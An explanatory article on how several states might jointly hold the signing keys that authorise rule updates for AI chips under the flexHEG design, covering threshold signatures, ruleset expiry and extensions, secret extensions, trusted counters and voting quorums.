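# Multilateral custody of the keys that authorize AI chip policy updates

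## What AI chip governance keys are and why states might share them

Companies train and run large AI models in data centres, on thousands of specialised processors known as AI chips, or accelerators. These chips run firmware, which is low-level code that controls how the hardware behaves. A manufacturer can build a chip to refuse any firmware that lacks the right digital signature. Since 2024, a small group of researchers has proposed using this signature check for political purposes. The firmware would enforce a ruleset, meaning machine-readable rules on what the chip may compute. The chip would accept a new ruleset, or new firmware to enforce it, only if signed with a particular private key, called a governance key.

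Under multilateral custody, several states would hold the signing authority jointly, or an international body would hold it, so that no state could change the rules alone. Governments that fear an unrestrained race in AI might limit their own chips if the same limits applied to their rivals' chips. They would be much less willing if one rival held the key used to set those limits.

### How a signature controls a chip

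A signature scheme gives its user two linked numbers: a private key, which the user keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may know. To sign a firmware file, the holder first runs it through a hash function, which reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint. Changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint. The holder then combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature. For a message *m*, a hash function H, a private key *sk* and a public key *pk*:

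*s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)), and Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), *s*) returns true or false.

Checking a signature takes only the public key, and with a sound scheme, nobody knows a practical way to derive the private key from the public one. A chip can therefore store the public key in protected memory without containing anything that would help its owner forge a signature. Large quantum computers would break many of the schemes now in use, which is why *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) recommends quantum-resistant signatures.

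Two existing defences build on this check, and *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) relies on both. Secure Boot verifies the manufacturer's signature before the chip starts. Rollback protection stores the lowest permitted version number in a counter that can only increase, so an owner cannot return to an older, validly signed file with weaker restrictions. Neither defence is complete. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone with physical access disturbs the chip's voltage at the moment of the signature check. A chip without protection against this attack may then run unsigned code.

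A successful check shows only that someone able to use the private key signed this exact file. It cannot show whether a government approved the file, whether the official who signed it had orders to do so, or whether the signer had stolen the key. The chip accepts any update signed with the key, and an update can also replace the list of public keys that the chip will accept in future. Petrie and Aarne include this feature because the parties to an agreement will change over the years, but it also means that one improper update could transfer control permanently. At present, the chip's manufacturer has this control.

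Dividing the authority to approve updates among several signers takes little extra code. In Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode, the device stores a list of *n* authorised signers with their public keys, and the number of signatures required, *k*. It hashes the new firmware and checks the signatures that came with it, skipping any from an unlisted signer and any second signature from the same signer. It accepts the update once it has counted *k* valid signatures. The hard part is deciding who the signers are, how they guard their keys, and what happens when they disagree.

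### The flexHEG design

A signed ruleset is useful only if the chip's hardware enforces it. The most developed proposal for such hardware is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first of three linked reports commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The design adds a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and everything it connects to, where it can read the data and instructions passing in both directions, check them against the rules and block the chip from operating. The enclosure surrounds the AI chip, the guarantee processor and their memory. If its sensors detect an intrusion, the device wipes its secrets, including the key it uses to sign claims about its own use. It can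 also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

If states only want to check what a chip has done, the enclosure only has to show signs of tampering, because inspectors can find the damage later. To enforce rules on what the chip does in future, they also need the self-destruct response. Otherwise, an owner who no longer cares about getting caught could break in, disable the guarantee processor and keep using the chip.

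The rules might cap the total computation used to train one model, require a safety test at intervals during training, or let a powerful model run only on approved devices. They are meant to be updateable because nobody can say in advance which of these will matter. But a guarantee processor can detect only the computations being run, not their purpose. A model searching a program for security flaws does much the same arithmetic whether its user means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

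In David "davidad" Dalrymple's original, more ambitious concept, devices would enforce a jointly agreed ruleset without reporting to any authority. The ruleset would also restrict all later rulesets, so that no future majority could use the chips for surveillance. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that this restriction on later rulesets is most likely infeasible, at least for early devices. It would require a formal language precise enough to define terms such as "backdoor", and a bottom layer of firmware that had to be right the first time because nobody could ever correct it. This makes custody considerably more important, because if the hardware cannot rule out abusive rules, the main protection against them is the judgement of whoever holds the keys.

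### Checking compliance or enforcing it

Some agreements built on such chips do not need shared keys. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish verification-based agreements from ruleset-based ones. In a verification-based agreement, states use the devices to prove to one another that they are following agreed norms. The hardware does not stop violations, so the parties comply because they expect others to retaliate against a violation, probably by ceasing to comply themselves.

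Such an agreement can leave updates voluntary. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), explains why: a device's signed claim identifies the set of rules it refers to, so a state that keeps running old rules cannot pass them off as the new ones. Somebody still has to sign the firmware that produces these claims, and the other parties have to trust that firmware. But a state that dislikes a new version can decline to install it, and a state that distrusts one can disregard the claims it produces, so neither needs control over the other's key.

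In the ruleset kind, the devices themselves refuse forbidden computations. Updates cannot be voluntary, because an owner could escape a new rule by never installing it, so someone must have the power to impose updates on every chip. If the United States alone held that power, it could loosen the limits on American data centres or tighten those on Chinese ones with a single file. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that devices accept a rule change only if all participants, or a large fraction of them, sign it.

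States might accept such a demanding arrangement because no participant can rewrite the rules alone, so none can abandon them overnight. A country that is strong today but falling behind in AI would keep a say over the technology after its bargaining power had faded. Aarne and Petrie argue that this could remove a motive for using force while the country still had the advantage. A state able to produce its own chips could still leave gradually by making chips without the guarantee processor, but this would at least give the others time to react.

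Aarne and Petrie nonetheless think verification would probably be the more stable basis, if it addresses the risks in question, because a state would gain less by defecting first. Under verification, the other states can drop their own restraints as soon as they detect a violation. Under a binding ruleset, a state that has secretly learned to bypass its devices gets a longer head start, because its rivals must first find a way around their own devices. In Aarne and Petrie's simple model, two blocs can stay in an agreement or race. Staying in can be rational if winning the race is worth about 1.5 times as much as today's balance of power, the first defector has at most a 75% chance of winning, and racing carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe.

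In a rough calculation that counts both losing and catastrophe as zero, defecting is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for staying in the agreement. Counting catastrophe as somewhat worse than losing makes staying in the better choice, but a larger head start can make defecting better again. The case for shared keys therefore depends on the enclosures holding. It is strongest where even a brief violation could be decisive and retaliation would come too late, a situation that Aarne and Petrie did not find particularly plausible in 2025.

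### From approving training runs to signing rules

Joint control of AI chips was first proposed for individual computations. In February 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry and colleagues, proposed dividing control of the "start switch" for very large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. Chips would begin work only once every party had cryptographically signed that workload. The paper compared this with permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent the use of a nuclear weapon without authorization from more than one person. It called the proposal speculative and said that only extreme circumstances might justify it.

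Sastry and colleagues also identified two drawbacks. Each party with a veto gains great power over technical progress. Signers also need information about a training run to judge it, and the developer may regard that information as a trade secret. Cryptographic proofs that establish one fact about a run without revealing the rest might help, but the researchers left that to future work.

In August 2024, the flexHEG group proposed that several parties jointly sign changes to the rules chips enforce, rather than individual training runs, as in the earlier idea. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), called for firmware that would reflect the outcome of a multilateral decision, with multisignatures as one way to authorize it. The interim report by Petrie and colleagues specified that *k* of *n* parties would sign each update, and that any update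 could change both the list of parties and the number required. The stated purpose was to keep a single actor from imposing excessive restrictions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It lists multiparty approval of training runs among the hardware features that member states could require in a later phase. Belfield likens this approval to "distributing a veto", and part of the appeal for him is that stolen or smuggled chips would be useless without it.

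The 2025 flexHEG reports allow for both, and for a further kind of signature, the operating licence, which permits a device to keep working, or to perform some class of large computation, for a limited time. An authority can stop a user by declining to renew the licence. Petrie and colleagues point out that this is the only reliable remote off switch, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and can block a command to stop, but cannot forge a valid licence. Several governments could share this power too. If a licence from any one of them is enough, a user loses access only when they all refuse, whereas if all must sign, any one of them can shut the user down.

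These three uses of a signature place different demands on keyholders. Approving training runs requires case-by-case decisions, perhaps under commercial time pressure, and access to sensitive plans. Renewing licences is routine, but it lets the signer single out one company or country. A ruleset applies to everyone equally and changes less often, and its signers need to study the proposed rules and code but don't need to see anyone's workload. Rule changes are therefore the best suited of the three to slow, formal, multinational procedures. However, a mistake in a ruleset can have wider effects, because one signed file can reach every chip in the system.

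### How far the technology has come

No deployed AI chip is known to accept a policy signed jointly by several states. The most recent broad assessment of readiness, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Multiparty cryptographic control of training runs, a category in which Ansari includes jointly approved licences, had no prototype and received the lowest rating. Open problems included how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories and what to do when one of them fails to respond. FlexHEG was rated one step higher, as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.

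Some of the underlying technology is already on the market. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has cryptographic keys fused into it at manufacture, checks at startup that its firmware is signed, and can produce signed reports on its own state. Ansari judges that these commercial features still fall well short of hardware that could resist a hostile government with physical access, though the gap is narrowing.

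The August memo predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, and the interim report mentioned a proof of concept being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, though its builders did not intend it to meet the full security requirements. Even a finished design would spread slowly. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chips, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The full changeover would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts serious work. If that work started in January 2027, the changeover would finish between late 2030 and the end of 2034. Firmware changes to existing chips would be faster, but they would need the chip designers' cooperation and would still be subject to any weaknesses in the hardware.

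Joint control of rules has not become a standard part of treaty proposals either. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Four include approval by an authority before training, and three include licensing through firmware. The paper's table has no entry for jointly signed rule changes. This is weak evidence of neglect, since the comparison groups similar measures and leaves out papers that introduce only one policy. Still, who would hold the keys has received far less attention than how to find hidden chips or inspect known ones.

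### Four approvers and three ways to fail

Suppose such chips existed and four parties had agreed to govern them: the United States, China, the European Union and a bloc of other states. Each is an approver, meaning that its signature counts towards authorizing an update. This follows the simplest arrangement in Aarne and Petrie, where the approvers are major states or groups of states and the factory writes their public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly. Aarne and Petrie suggest a collective seat to give smaller countries a stake in a system that the largest powers would otherwise run.

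Custody could fail these four by allowing a signature they never approved. A thief might copy a key, an official might take a bribe, or an intruder might swap the file after the meeting that approves it but before it is signed. Chips around the world would accept the resulting update as valid. Undoing the damage could be difficult, because rollback protection would block a return to the previous version, and the false update might have removed some of the approvers from the list of accepted signers.

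Signing can also stop when the approvers need it. One of them may lose its key, or lose contact with the place where the key is kept, while a dangerous firmware flaw remains unrepaired. An approver may also refuse to sign, often legitimately, since some states would join only because they get a veto. Aarne and Petrie worry about a more calculated refusal, in which a state discovers how to bypass the rules on its own chips and then withholds its signature from any change, leaving everyone else bound by limits that it has escaped. They think that this possibility alone could make a binding ruleset unacceptable to important states. Requiring all four signatures protects well against theft, because a thief would need every key, but it also lets any one of the four block a repair.

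The remaining danger is that rightful keyholders produce a valid signature and conceal it. All four approvers might publicly adopt stricter rules, and two of them might then secretly sign a message extending the old rules in their own data centres. If the system accepts two signatures for such an extension, the chips there will keep applying the old rules, and as Aarne and Petrie note, those chips cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists. Counting signatures on the chip would not reveal the secret extension, so the other approvers would need a way to see everything that each key has ever signed.

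## How jointly signed rules would be issued, expire and be extended

An appendix to Aarne and Petrie's report on international security gives the fullest account of how shared signing authority would work from month to month. In what they call a simple but likely workable configuration, every approver must sign each new version of the firmware and ruleset. Each version expires after a period written into it, for example three months. If the approvers cannot agree on a replacement in time, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can sign a lifetime extension, which keeps the current version valid for longer without changing it.

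### Why versions need every signature and an expiry date

Requiring every approver's signature guards against abuse, because any approver can block a rule that it thinks targets its own companies. But it also lets the least worried approver decide how strict the rules can be, since a restriction passes only once that approver accepts that the danger justifies it. Adding approvers slows agreement and makes it more likely that one of them will tolerate a lot of risk. Aarne and Petrie therefore assume a small group.

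The expiry date keeps owners from escaping a new restriction by never installing the update. A clock in the device tracks the version's lifetime, and when the version expires, the device locks down or falls back to a more restrictive baseline ruleset. Approvers would need to issue updates even if they wanted no change of policy, because engineers will find bugs and rules written for older AI techniques will not cover new ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of about a month for the first versions, longer ones as the firmware becomes more stable, and shorter ones again if AI development speeds up.

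Petrie and Aarne describe a variant in which a renewable operating licence sets both the deadline and the lowest version number that may still run. Licences can arrive by any channel, so the chip needs no internet connection. The device could measure the time since the last licence with a secure clock or by counting the chip's operating cycles. With a cycle counter, an owner could keep chips idle and save up permitted running time for later. Petrie and Aarne think usage reports might reduce that risk.

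Approvers could instead ask owners to report which version their chips run, and threaten retaliation against anyone who falls behind. Aarne and Petrie see a problem whether or not chips can return to an older version. If they can, an owner can report the new version and then switch back. If they can't, a state can delay its own installation until its rivals have installed a new restriction, and then it alone can do what the restriction forbids. Expiry dates limit that period to the time left before the old version expires, but don't eliminate it.

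They also create the danger that a failed negotiation could switch off every chip in the system, which is why there are lifetime extensions.

### One cycle with four approvers

Suppose version 7 of the ruleset expires at the end of 31 March 2035. In February the European Union proposes version 8, which lowers the limit on the computation allowed for training one model. By 20 March the European Union, China and the bloc of other states have signed it, but the United States has not. A chip that receives version 8 rejects it because it has only three of the four valid signatures required.

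Without an extension, every chip would lock down on 1 April, including the chips of the three approvers that had signed. On 25 March, those three sign an extension of version 7 to 30 June, which the chips accept because three out of four is a majority. The United States has kept the old limit, but it could not use its veto to shut down the chips. Any known bug in version 7 also remains, since an extension can't alter the firmware.

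On 10 May the four agree on a milder version 8 and sign it. Data centres can install it that day, but version 7 stays valid until 30 June, so an owner can keep to the looser limit for another seven weeks. This delay is possible because three approvers signed an extension in good faith. Licences of the kind Petrie and Aarne describe could shorten it. If every chip needed a new licence on 1 June, that licence could set version 8 as the minimum and retire version 7 about a month early.

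Shorter lifetimes and extensions would also reduce the delay, but they would create more deadlines. Three-month lifetimes produce four deadlines a year and one-month lifetimes produce twelve, and each deadline is another occasion for bargaining. Operators would also have more files to load. For isolated data centres, Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction, so that licences could enter without anything leaking out.

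### Holdouts and broken controls

Without extensions, each approver could use every expiry date to threaten the others. For example, the bloc of other states could announce in late March that it would sign nothing until the other three approvers gave it better access to advanced models. Those three would have to concede or lose the use of their chips on 1 April. The bloc's own chips would stop as well, so the threat is most believable from an approver that owns few chips or depends on them least.

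A threat to refuse to sign is also believable from an approver whose own chips would keep running. Suppose American engineers secretly find a flaw that lets them disable the guarantee processors in their own data centres. The United States could then shut down everyone else's chips by refusing to sign, while continuing to use its own. Aarne and Petrie consider this a particularly dangerous form of the holdout problem, and it is one of their reasons for allowing extensions.

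An extension would prevent the shutdown, but the other three would still be bound by limits that the United States had escaped, because they couldn't loosen those limits unless the United States also signed.

Petrie and Aarne mention an option that might soften this, which is to require different numbers of signatures for different kinds of change. Replacing the firmware might take a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a setting within a range everyone had approved in advance. If the training limit were such a setting, three approvers could raise it within that range without the fourth. They could also lower it against the fourth's wishes in an ordinary dispute, so a state that insisted on a veto would probably want a narrow range.

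### Secret extensions

Requiring fewer signatures for an extension makes it harder for a holdout to stop the system, but easier to extend the old rules in secret. In the simplest arrangement that Aarne and Petrie consider, one approver's signature is enough. On the evening of 10 May, after all four approvers have publicly signed version 8, one of them could sign an extension keeping version 7 valid until the end of the year and send it only to a few of its own data centres.

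Computer scientists call this equivocation: making conflicting statements to different listeners. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023), a study of trusted components in systems that must reach agreement despite faulty members, distinguishes detecting equivocation from preventing it. Detection requires someone to compare the conflicting statements, so a cheater can avoid it by never disclosing one of them. A secret extension is easy to hide because only the cheater's own chips need to receive it. The cheater may not be the approver. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) points out that, with public logs, an attacker with stolen keys can show false records to chosen targets without the legitimate operator's knowledge.

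Aarne and Petrie suggest three remedies, which approvers could combine: requiring more signatures for an extension, making chips report their firmware version, and building signing devices that cannot secretly sign conflicting messages.

### More signatures for an extension

Raising the number of signatures is technically simple, but it brings the holdout back. If there are *n* approvers and *e* of them must sign an extension, then any *e* approvers can extend the old rules in secret, and any *n* − *e* + 1 can block an extension by refusing to sign. For the four approvers, this gives:

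| Signatures an extension needs | Fewest approvers who can extend in secret | Fewest approvers who can block an extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to five, so making one kind of abuse harder makes the other easier. Requiring either two or three signatures would stop any approver from doing damage alone. If two were required, the United States and the European Union could secretly extend the old rules together. A three-signature requirement would prevent this, but the two could then threaten to let everyone's chips lock down.

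A smaller group makes this worse. If there were three approvers and an extension needed a majority, any two could refuse to sign and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie add that some people might welcome this leverage, because approvers could use it to press for a fairer distribution of AI's benefits or for stricter safety rules.

### Chips that report their version

In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement of which firmware it is running. If each data centre had to supply these statements after 10 May, the other approvers could see which chips still ran version 7. Rollback protection would keep an owner from installing version 8 for the check and then going back to version 7.

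The other approvers also need to know what the chip runs between checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several ways to show that firmware has stayed in place. A hardware counter could reveal a swap. Inspectors could send queries at random times and require a very fast reply. Electricity meters outside the chip could help confirm that the chip had run continuously. A firmware update could also make it infeasible to disable Secure Boot.

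All of these methods need a chip that somebody can query. Aarne and Petrie object that a state could report some chips as lost in transit when it had moved them to a secret data centre. Current records would not rule this out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Some of the rest were attributed to China and to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions still had no known owner. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, but they may miss smaller ones.

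Aarne and Petrie suggest that operating licences for individual devices could help rebuild confidence after a genuine loss, because the approvers could refuse to renew the licences of missing chips. This works only if each approver can prove that it has not secretly issued a licence, and it is much harder to prove that a signature does not exist than to produce one that does. They think the proof would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the private key.

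### Signing devices that number everything

Such evidence could come from the signing devices themselves. Aarne and Petrie propose keeping each approver's governance key inside a guarantee processor like those on the AI chips. The device would put a serial number or time stamp in every update and extension, remember what it had signed, and refuse to sign anything that conflicted with an earlier signature. They leave the details to further research, but computer scientists have studied the basic component for years. Levin, Douceur and colleagues (2009), in *TrInc*, built one from little more than a key and a counter that never goes down. In the version that Ben-David and Nayak (2021), in *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication*, analyse, the device signs three things together:

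(*prev*, *c*, *m*)

Here *m* is the message, *c* is its number, and *prev* is the number of the last message the device signed. The device signs only if *c* is higher than every number it has already used, so no two messages can share a number. A missing message leaves a visible gap.

Suppose China's last public signature was number 40, on the March extension. On 10 May its device signs version 8 as number 41, and that evening it signs a secret extension of version 7 as number 42. The secret extension lists number 41 as its predecessor, but the chips in the hidden data centre have received nothing later than number 40. If their firmware requires an unbroken sequence, they will reject the extension until they receive number 41, which is version 8. If China instead signed the secret extension first, as number 41, version 8 would be number 42 and list number 41 as its predecessor. The other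 approvers could then demand to see number 41 before adding their own signatures to version 8.

This works only if the chip itself checks for gaps. Ben-David and Nayak stress that trusted hardware of this kind prevents conflicting statements but does not guarantee that any message arrives. Without the check, a chip that accepted every correctly numbered extension would still have no record of version 8. The other approvers would notice the gap only at China's next public signature, perhaps months later.

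Aarne and Petrie's stricter idea, in which the device refuses to sign conflicting messages, can cause a deadlock. Suppose three approvers sign version 8 and the fourth then backs out. Version 8 is not valid, but the three signing devices now treat an extension of version 7 as a conflict and refuse to sign it, so the fourth approver regains the power to shut everything down. The devices could allow the extension if they could verify that version 8 was never completed, but a cheating owner could make it look incomplete by withholding the final signature from its own device. Numbering without refusal avoids this deadlock, since it allows both signatures and makes it hard to keep either one secret.

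Either design fails if the counter can go backwards or if a copy of the key exists outside the signing device. *Scalable Byzantine Consensus via Hardware-assisted Secret Sharing* (2016) deals with the first problem in ordinary computer networks. It includes a way to reset the counter so that machines that have crashed can rejoin. A machine that reset its counter at the wrong moment could give two different messages the same number, so the paper adds a rule that the other machines do not cooperate with it until it has given up its leading role. Approvers would face the same problem whenever they had to replace a broken signing device. A backup copy of the key outside the device would be worse, because its holder could sign with any number.

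A public log could provide some protection that does not depend on the signing devices. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust"* proposes having many independent witnesses check and sign each new log entry. With more than 3,000 witnesses, even 1,000 working together could not show different people different versions of the log. AI chips could refuse any extension that lacked enough witness signatures. A secret extension would then require a very large conspiracy. However, somebody would have to choose the witnesses, and the witnesses' keys would become part of the system that the approvers had to trust.

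### Accepting the veto

Aarne and Petrie also consider dropping extensions and letting any approver halt the whole system. On this view, AI development could affect humanity's survival, so it should continue only while all the major parties consent. If they failed to agree, a lockdown on 1 April would be the intended result.

Hospitals, banks and power grids might depend on chips that would stop when their ruleset expired. Expiry is more practical if the rules can separate research from deployment. Chips used to develop new models would then stop at expiry, while chips running existing models would fall back to a baseline ruleset that let them continue but prevented their use for research.

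A baseline ruleset would also protect some kinds of computation from whoever controlled the governance keys, so Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. If it covered most uses outside AI research, expiry would do much less harm and the approvers might not need extensions. States might also accept rule changes by majority vote, since a state that disliked a new ruleset could revert to the baseline. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would satisfy the largest powers, which would be unwilling to give up frontier AI research indefinitely.

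Petrie and colleagues suggest two ways to define what the baseline allows. It could permit any computation on a small enough cluster of chips, provided the devices confirmed the cluster's size and checked that its outside connections were too slow for it to form part of a larger one. It could also permit specific workloads that authorities had signed as safe, such as running a certain model with certain safeguards. That approval would be irrevocable, which is risky because people may discover a model's dangers only long after its release. If a single state could approve its own workloads this way, it could undermine the international rules.

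A cruder fallback would slow the chip down without examining its work. Ansari describes an "Offline Licensing" scheme, set out in a report by the research organisation RAND, in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can pay to unlock, which is a commercial precedent for the basic idea. The owner of a single chip would lose nearly all its performance, but the restriction weakens as the number of chips grows. In raw arithmetic, 100,000 chips at 1% can do as much as 1,000 chips at full speed.

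Aarne and Petrie say a baseline ruleset would be technically very challenging for early devices, and suggest adding it later. A right that nobody can revoke has to be in firmware that the approvers cannot force owners to replace, so any flaw in it could remain for the life of the chip. They also find it hard to choose how much the baseline should allow, because a generous one would leave too much computing power beyond the reach of later rules and a very strict one would offer little more protection than having none.

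### Limits on later rules

The approvers might worry less about majority votes, and about abuse in general, if the current ruleset could forbid certain kinds of future ruleset. Aarne and Petrie call this technically challenging too, and Petrie and colleagues judged it most likely infeasible in early devices. Fairness between states is especially hard to protect this way. The approvers might want to ban any future ruleset that puts a particular country at a disadvantage, but a chip would need a precise test for this. A rule that slows one type of chip could look neutral in code even if only one country used that type. Petrie and colleagues add that those with the power to set rules might decline to limit that power, even if the technology allowed it.

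Aarne and Petrie consider the most feasible of these limits to be a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser. It needs no formal definition of a looser rule, because the approvers could make updates voluntary and owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. This would remove much of the trouble with deadlines. Rules would not expire, so a holdout could not threaten a lockdown, and nobody would gain by secretly staying on the old version, because it would be stricter. But an approver that had broken its own chips' controls could still refuse to loosen everyone else's.

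The drawback is that the approvers could not force owners to install a security patch or accept a new restriction when new evidence showed a danger. They would therefore have to begin with very strict rules. Aarne and Petrie can imagine this only in unusual circumstances, such as after a major AI accident that convinced governments of the risk but left them unsure of its extent. The first ruleset might ban every computation above a moderate size, and later versions would add exceptions for types of work that researchers had shown to be safe.

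Such chips would probably go first into data centres that run approved models. Frontier research, which the accident would have halted, could move to them gradually as the rules loosened. There could be some pressure to install even voluntary updates, because research chips running a later version could block the transfer of an advanced model to any device that had not installed the safeguards for it. The original size limit would be harder to correct. As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to reach a given capability, so work below the limit that was harmless when the approvers set it could become dangerous. With a true ratchet, the approvers could not lower the limit on chips already in use.

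## Choosing a quorum and deciding who has a veto

In the arrangement described so far, a new ruleset needs every approver's signature. The main alternative Aarne and Petrie consider is a vote, in which an update passes with a majority or supermajority and some states may have more votes than others. They think some large companies might have enough leverage to negotiate votes of their own. With voting, the chip would count votes instead of signatures and compare the total with the quorum, the number of votes an update needs. A small change in the quorum can give a state a veto or take one away.

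### Who can block an update

If *n* approvers have one vote each and an update needs *k* approvals, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals block it, because *n* − *k* refusals still leave the *k* signatures required. The same formula applies to new rulesets and lifetime extensions.

Aarne and Petrie write that a major state would need at least *n* − *k* votes to block new rules on its own, which is one vote too few. A state that relied on their figure could negotiate away its veto by accident. With ten votes and a quorum of seven, it would ask for three votes when it needed four, and the holders of the other seven could then pass any rule without it.

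The formula also works for unequal votes, with *n* as the total number of votes. If the United States and China have three votes each, and the European Union and the bloc of other states have two each, the total is ten. At a quorum of 8, three votes are enough to block, so the United States and China each have a veto, while the EU and the bloc can block only together. At a quorum of 7, blocking takes four votes, so no approver has a veto, but any two can block together.

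### How much power each approver has

The number of votes a state holds is a poor guide to its influence. A common measure of influence is the Banzhaf index, which Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, applies to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the 191-member body that lends to countries in financial trouble. To calculate it, one lists every winning coalition, meaning every group with enough votes to pass a proposal. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the group would fall short without it. If *η*ᵢ is the number of winning coalitions to which approver *i* is critical, its Banzhaf index is

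*β*ᵢ = *η*ᵢ / (*η*₁ + *η*₂ + … + *η*ₙ)

and the shares of all the approvers add up to 100%. For the four approvers, these are the winning coalitions:

| Quorum | Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | US, China, EU, others | 10 | US, China |
| 8 | US, China, EU | 8 | All three |
| 8 | US, China, others | 8 | All three |
| 7 | US, China, EU, others | 10 | None |
| 7 | US, China, EU | 8 | All three |
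| 7 | US, China, others | 8 | All three |
| 7 | US, EU, others | 7 | All three |
| 7 | China, EU, others | 7 | All three |

At a quorum of 8, the United States and China are each critical three times, and the EU and the bloc once each. Each large state therefore holds three of the eight critical positions, or 37.5% of the power, and each of the other two holds 12.5%. At a quorum of 7, every approver is critical three times, so all four have 25%, and the additional vote that the United States and China hold makes no difference.

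A quorum of 6 would let the United States and China pass a rule by themselves, although any three approvers could also pass one. Each large state would have a third of the power and 30% of the vote, and each of the others would have a sixth of the power and 20% of the vote. No other quorum above half brings power closer to vote shares. Petróczy found much the same for the IMF, where power matches votes best if a decision needs 58% or 60%. Proportional power would probably not reassure the EU and the bloc much if the two largest approvers could set the rules without them.

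A state can also hold a vote that never affects the outcome. Petróczy recalls that Luxembourg once had such a vote in the Council of what is now the European Union. The bloc of other states would be in the same position if it had one vote instead of two and the quorum stayed at 8. The other three would already have eight votes without it, and no smaller group could reach eight by adding it. Negotiators who bargain only over the number of votes can therefore overlook how much voting power they are giving away. Petróczy cites a study of one past change to the IMF's rules under which 38 countries lost voting weight but gained voting power.

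The Banzhaf index reveals little about vetoes, however. Each of the four approvers has 25% of the power both under unanimity, where all of them have a veto, and at a quorum of 7, where none does. In the IMF, the United States has 16.49% of the votes and 23.26% of the power when a decision needs half the votes. When a decision needs 85%, the American share of power falls to 2.91%, the same as Japan's, China's and Germany's, even though the United States can then block a decision alone. A coalition that only just reaches 85% needs nearly all of its larger members, so many countries are critical to it.

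Another measure in Petróczy's paper, the power of the body to act, is the fraction of all possible coalitions that can pass a proposal. It falls as the threshold rises. Four approvers can form 16 coalitions, counting the empty one. Six of these can pass an update at a quorum of 6, five at 7, three at 8 and one under unanimity. Both measures treat every coalition as equally likely, but some alliances are more likely than others. If the EU nearly always voted with the United States, the two would in practice hold a joint veto at a quorum of 7.

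### Naming the states that must agree

With only four approvers, weights mostly make a simple rule harder to read. At a quorum of 8, an update needs the United States, China and at least one of the other two. The approvers could write this into the chip without weights, as a rule requiring three of the four signatures, including the American and Chinese ones. This is a kind of double majority, because it depends on both how many approvers sign and which ones. A quorum of 7 is equivalent to requiring any three of the four signatures.

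The two ways of writing the rule give different results when membership changes. Suppose a fifth approver joins with two votes, raising the total to 12. If the quorum stays at eight, the other approvers' nine votes are enough without the United States, which loses its veto. The rule that names the United States would preserve the veto.

A quorum set as a percentage protects a state's veto only while voting shares hold steady, so a state that values its veto would be safer if the rule named it. The IMF's original articles, as recorded in the United States Statutes at Large, required four-fifths of the votes for any change in quotas, the financial contributions that largely determine members' votes. The threshold is now 85%. At four-fifths, today's American share would be too small to block a change. Boston University researchers calculated that strictly applying the IMF's own quota formula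 would cut that share to 13.99%, too small to block even at 85%, and they called this option a "non-starter".

The IMF also uses a double majority that gives no particular member a veto by name. An amendment to its articles needs three-fifths of the members as well as 85% of the votes, according to the table of special majorities in its handbook on financial operations (IMF, 2016). Requiring both prevents either a few large states or many small ones from amending the articles alone.

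The effect of any rule for four approvers also depends on how the EU and the bloc reach their own decisions. Suppose the bloc had 60 members and signed only by consensus. If all four approvers had to agree, any one of those members could stop a new ruleset for the whole world. If the bloc decided by simple majority, 31 members could commit the other 29. Even so, a study summarised by Petróczy found that merging the EU countries' votes at the IMF could benefit every one of them, depending on their internal voting rule. Aarne and Petrie mention the opposite idea, splitting a state's votes among several independent representatives, but they expect governments to make their representatives vote together.

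### Why large states want vetoes

A state that others can outvote has to trust every government that might one day form a majority against it. Aarne and Petrie write that such a majority might form over a political quarrel or to force the leading AI developer to share its technology. They therefore expect each major state to insist on enough votes to block a decision, which would effectively give it a veto.

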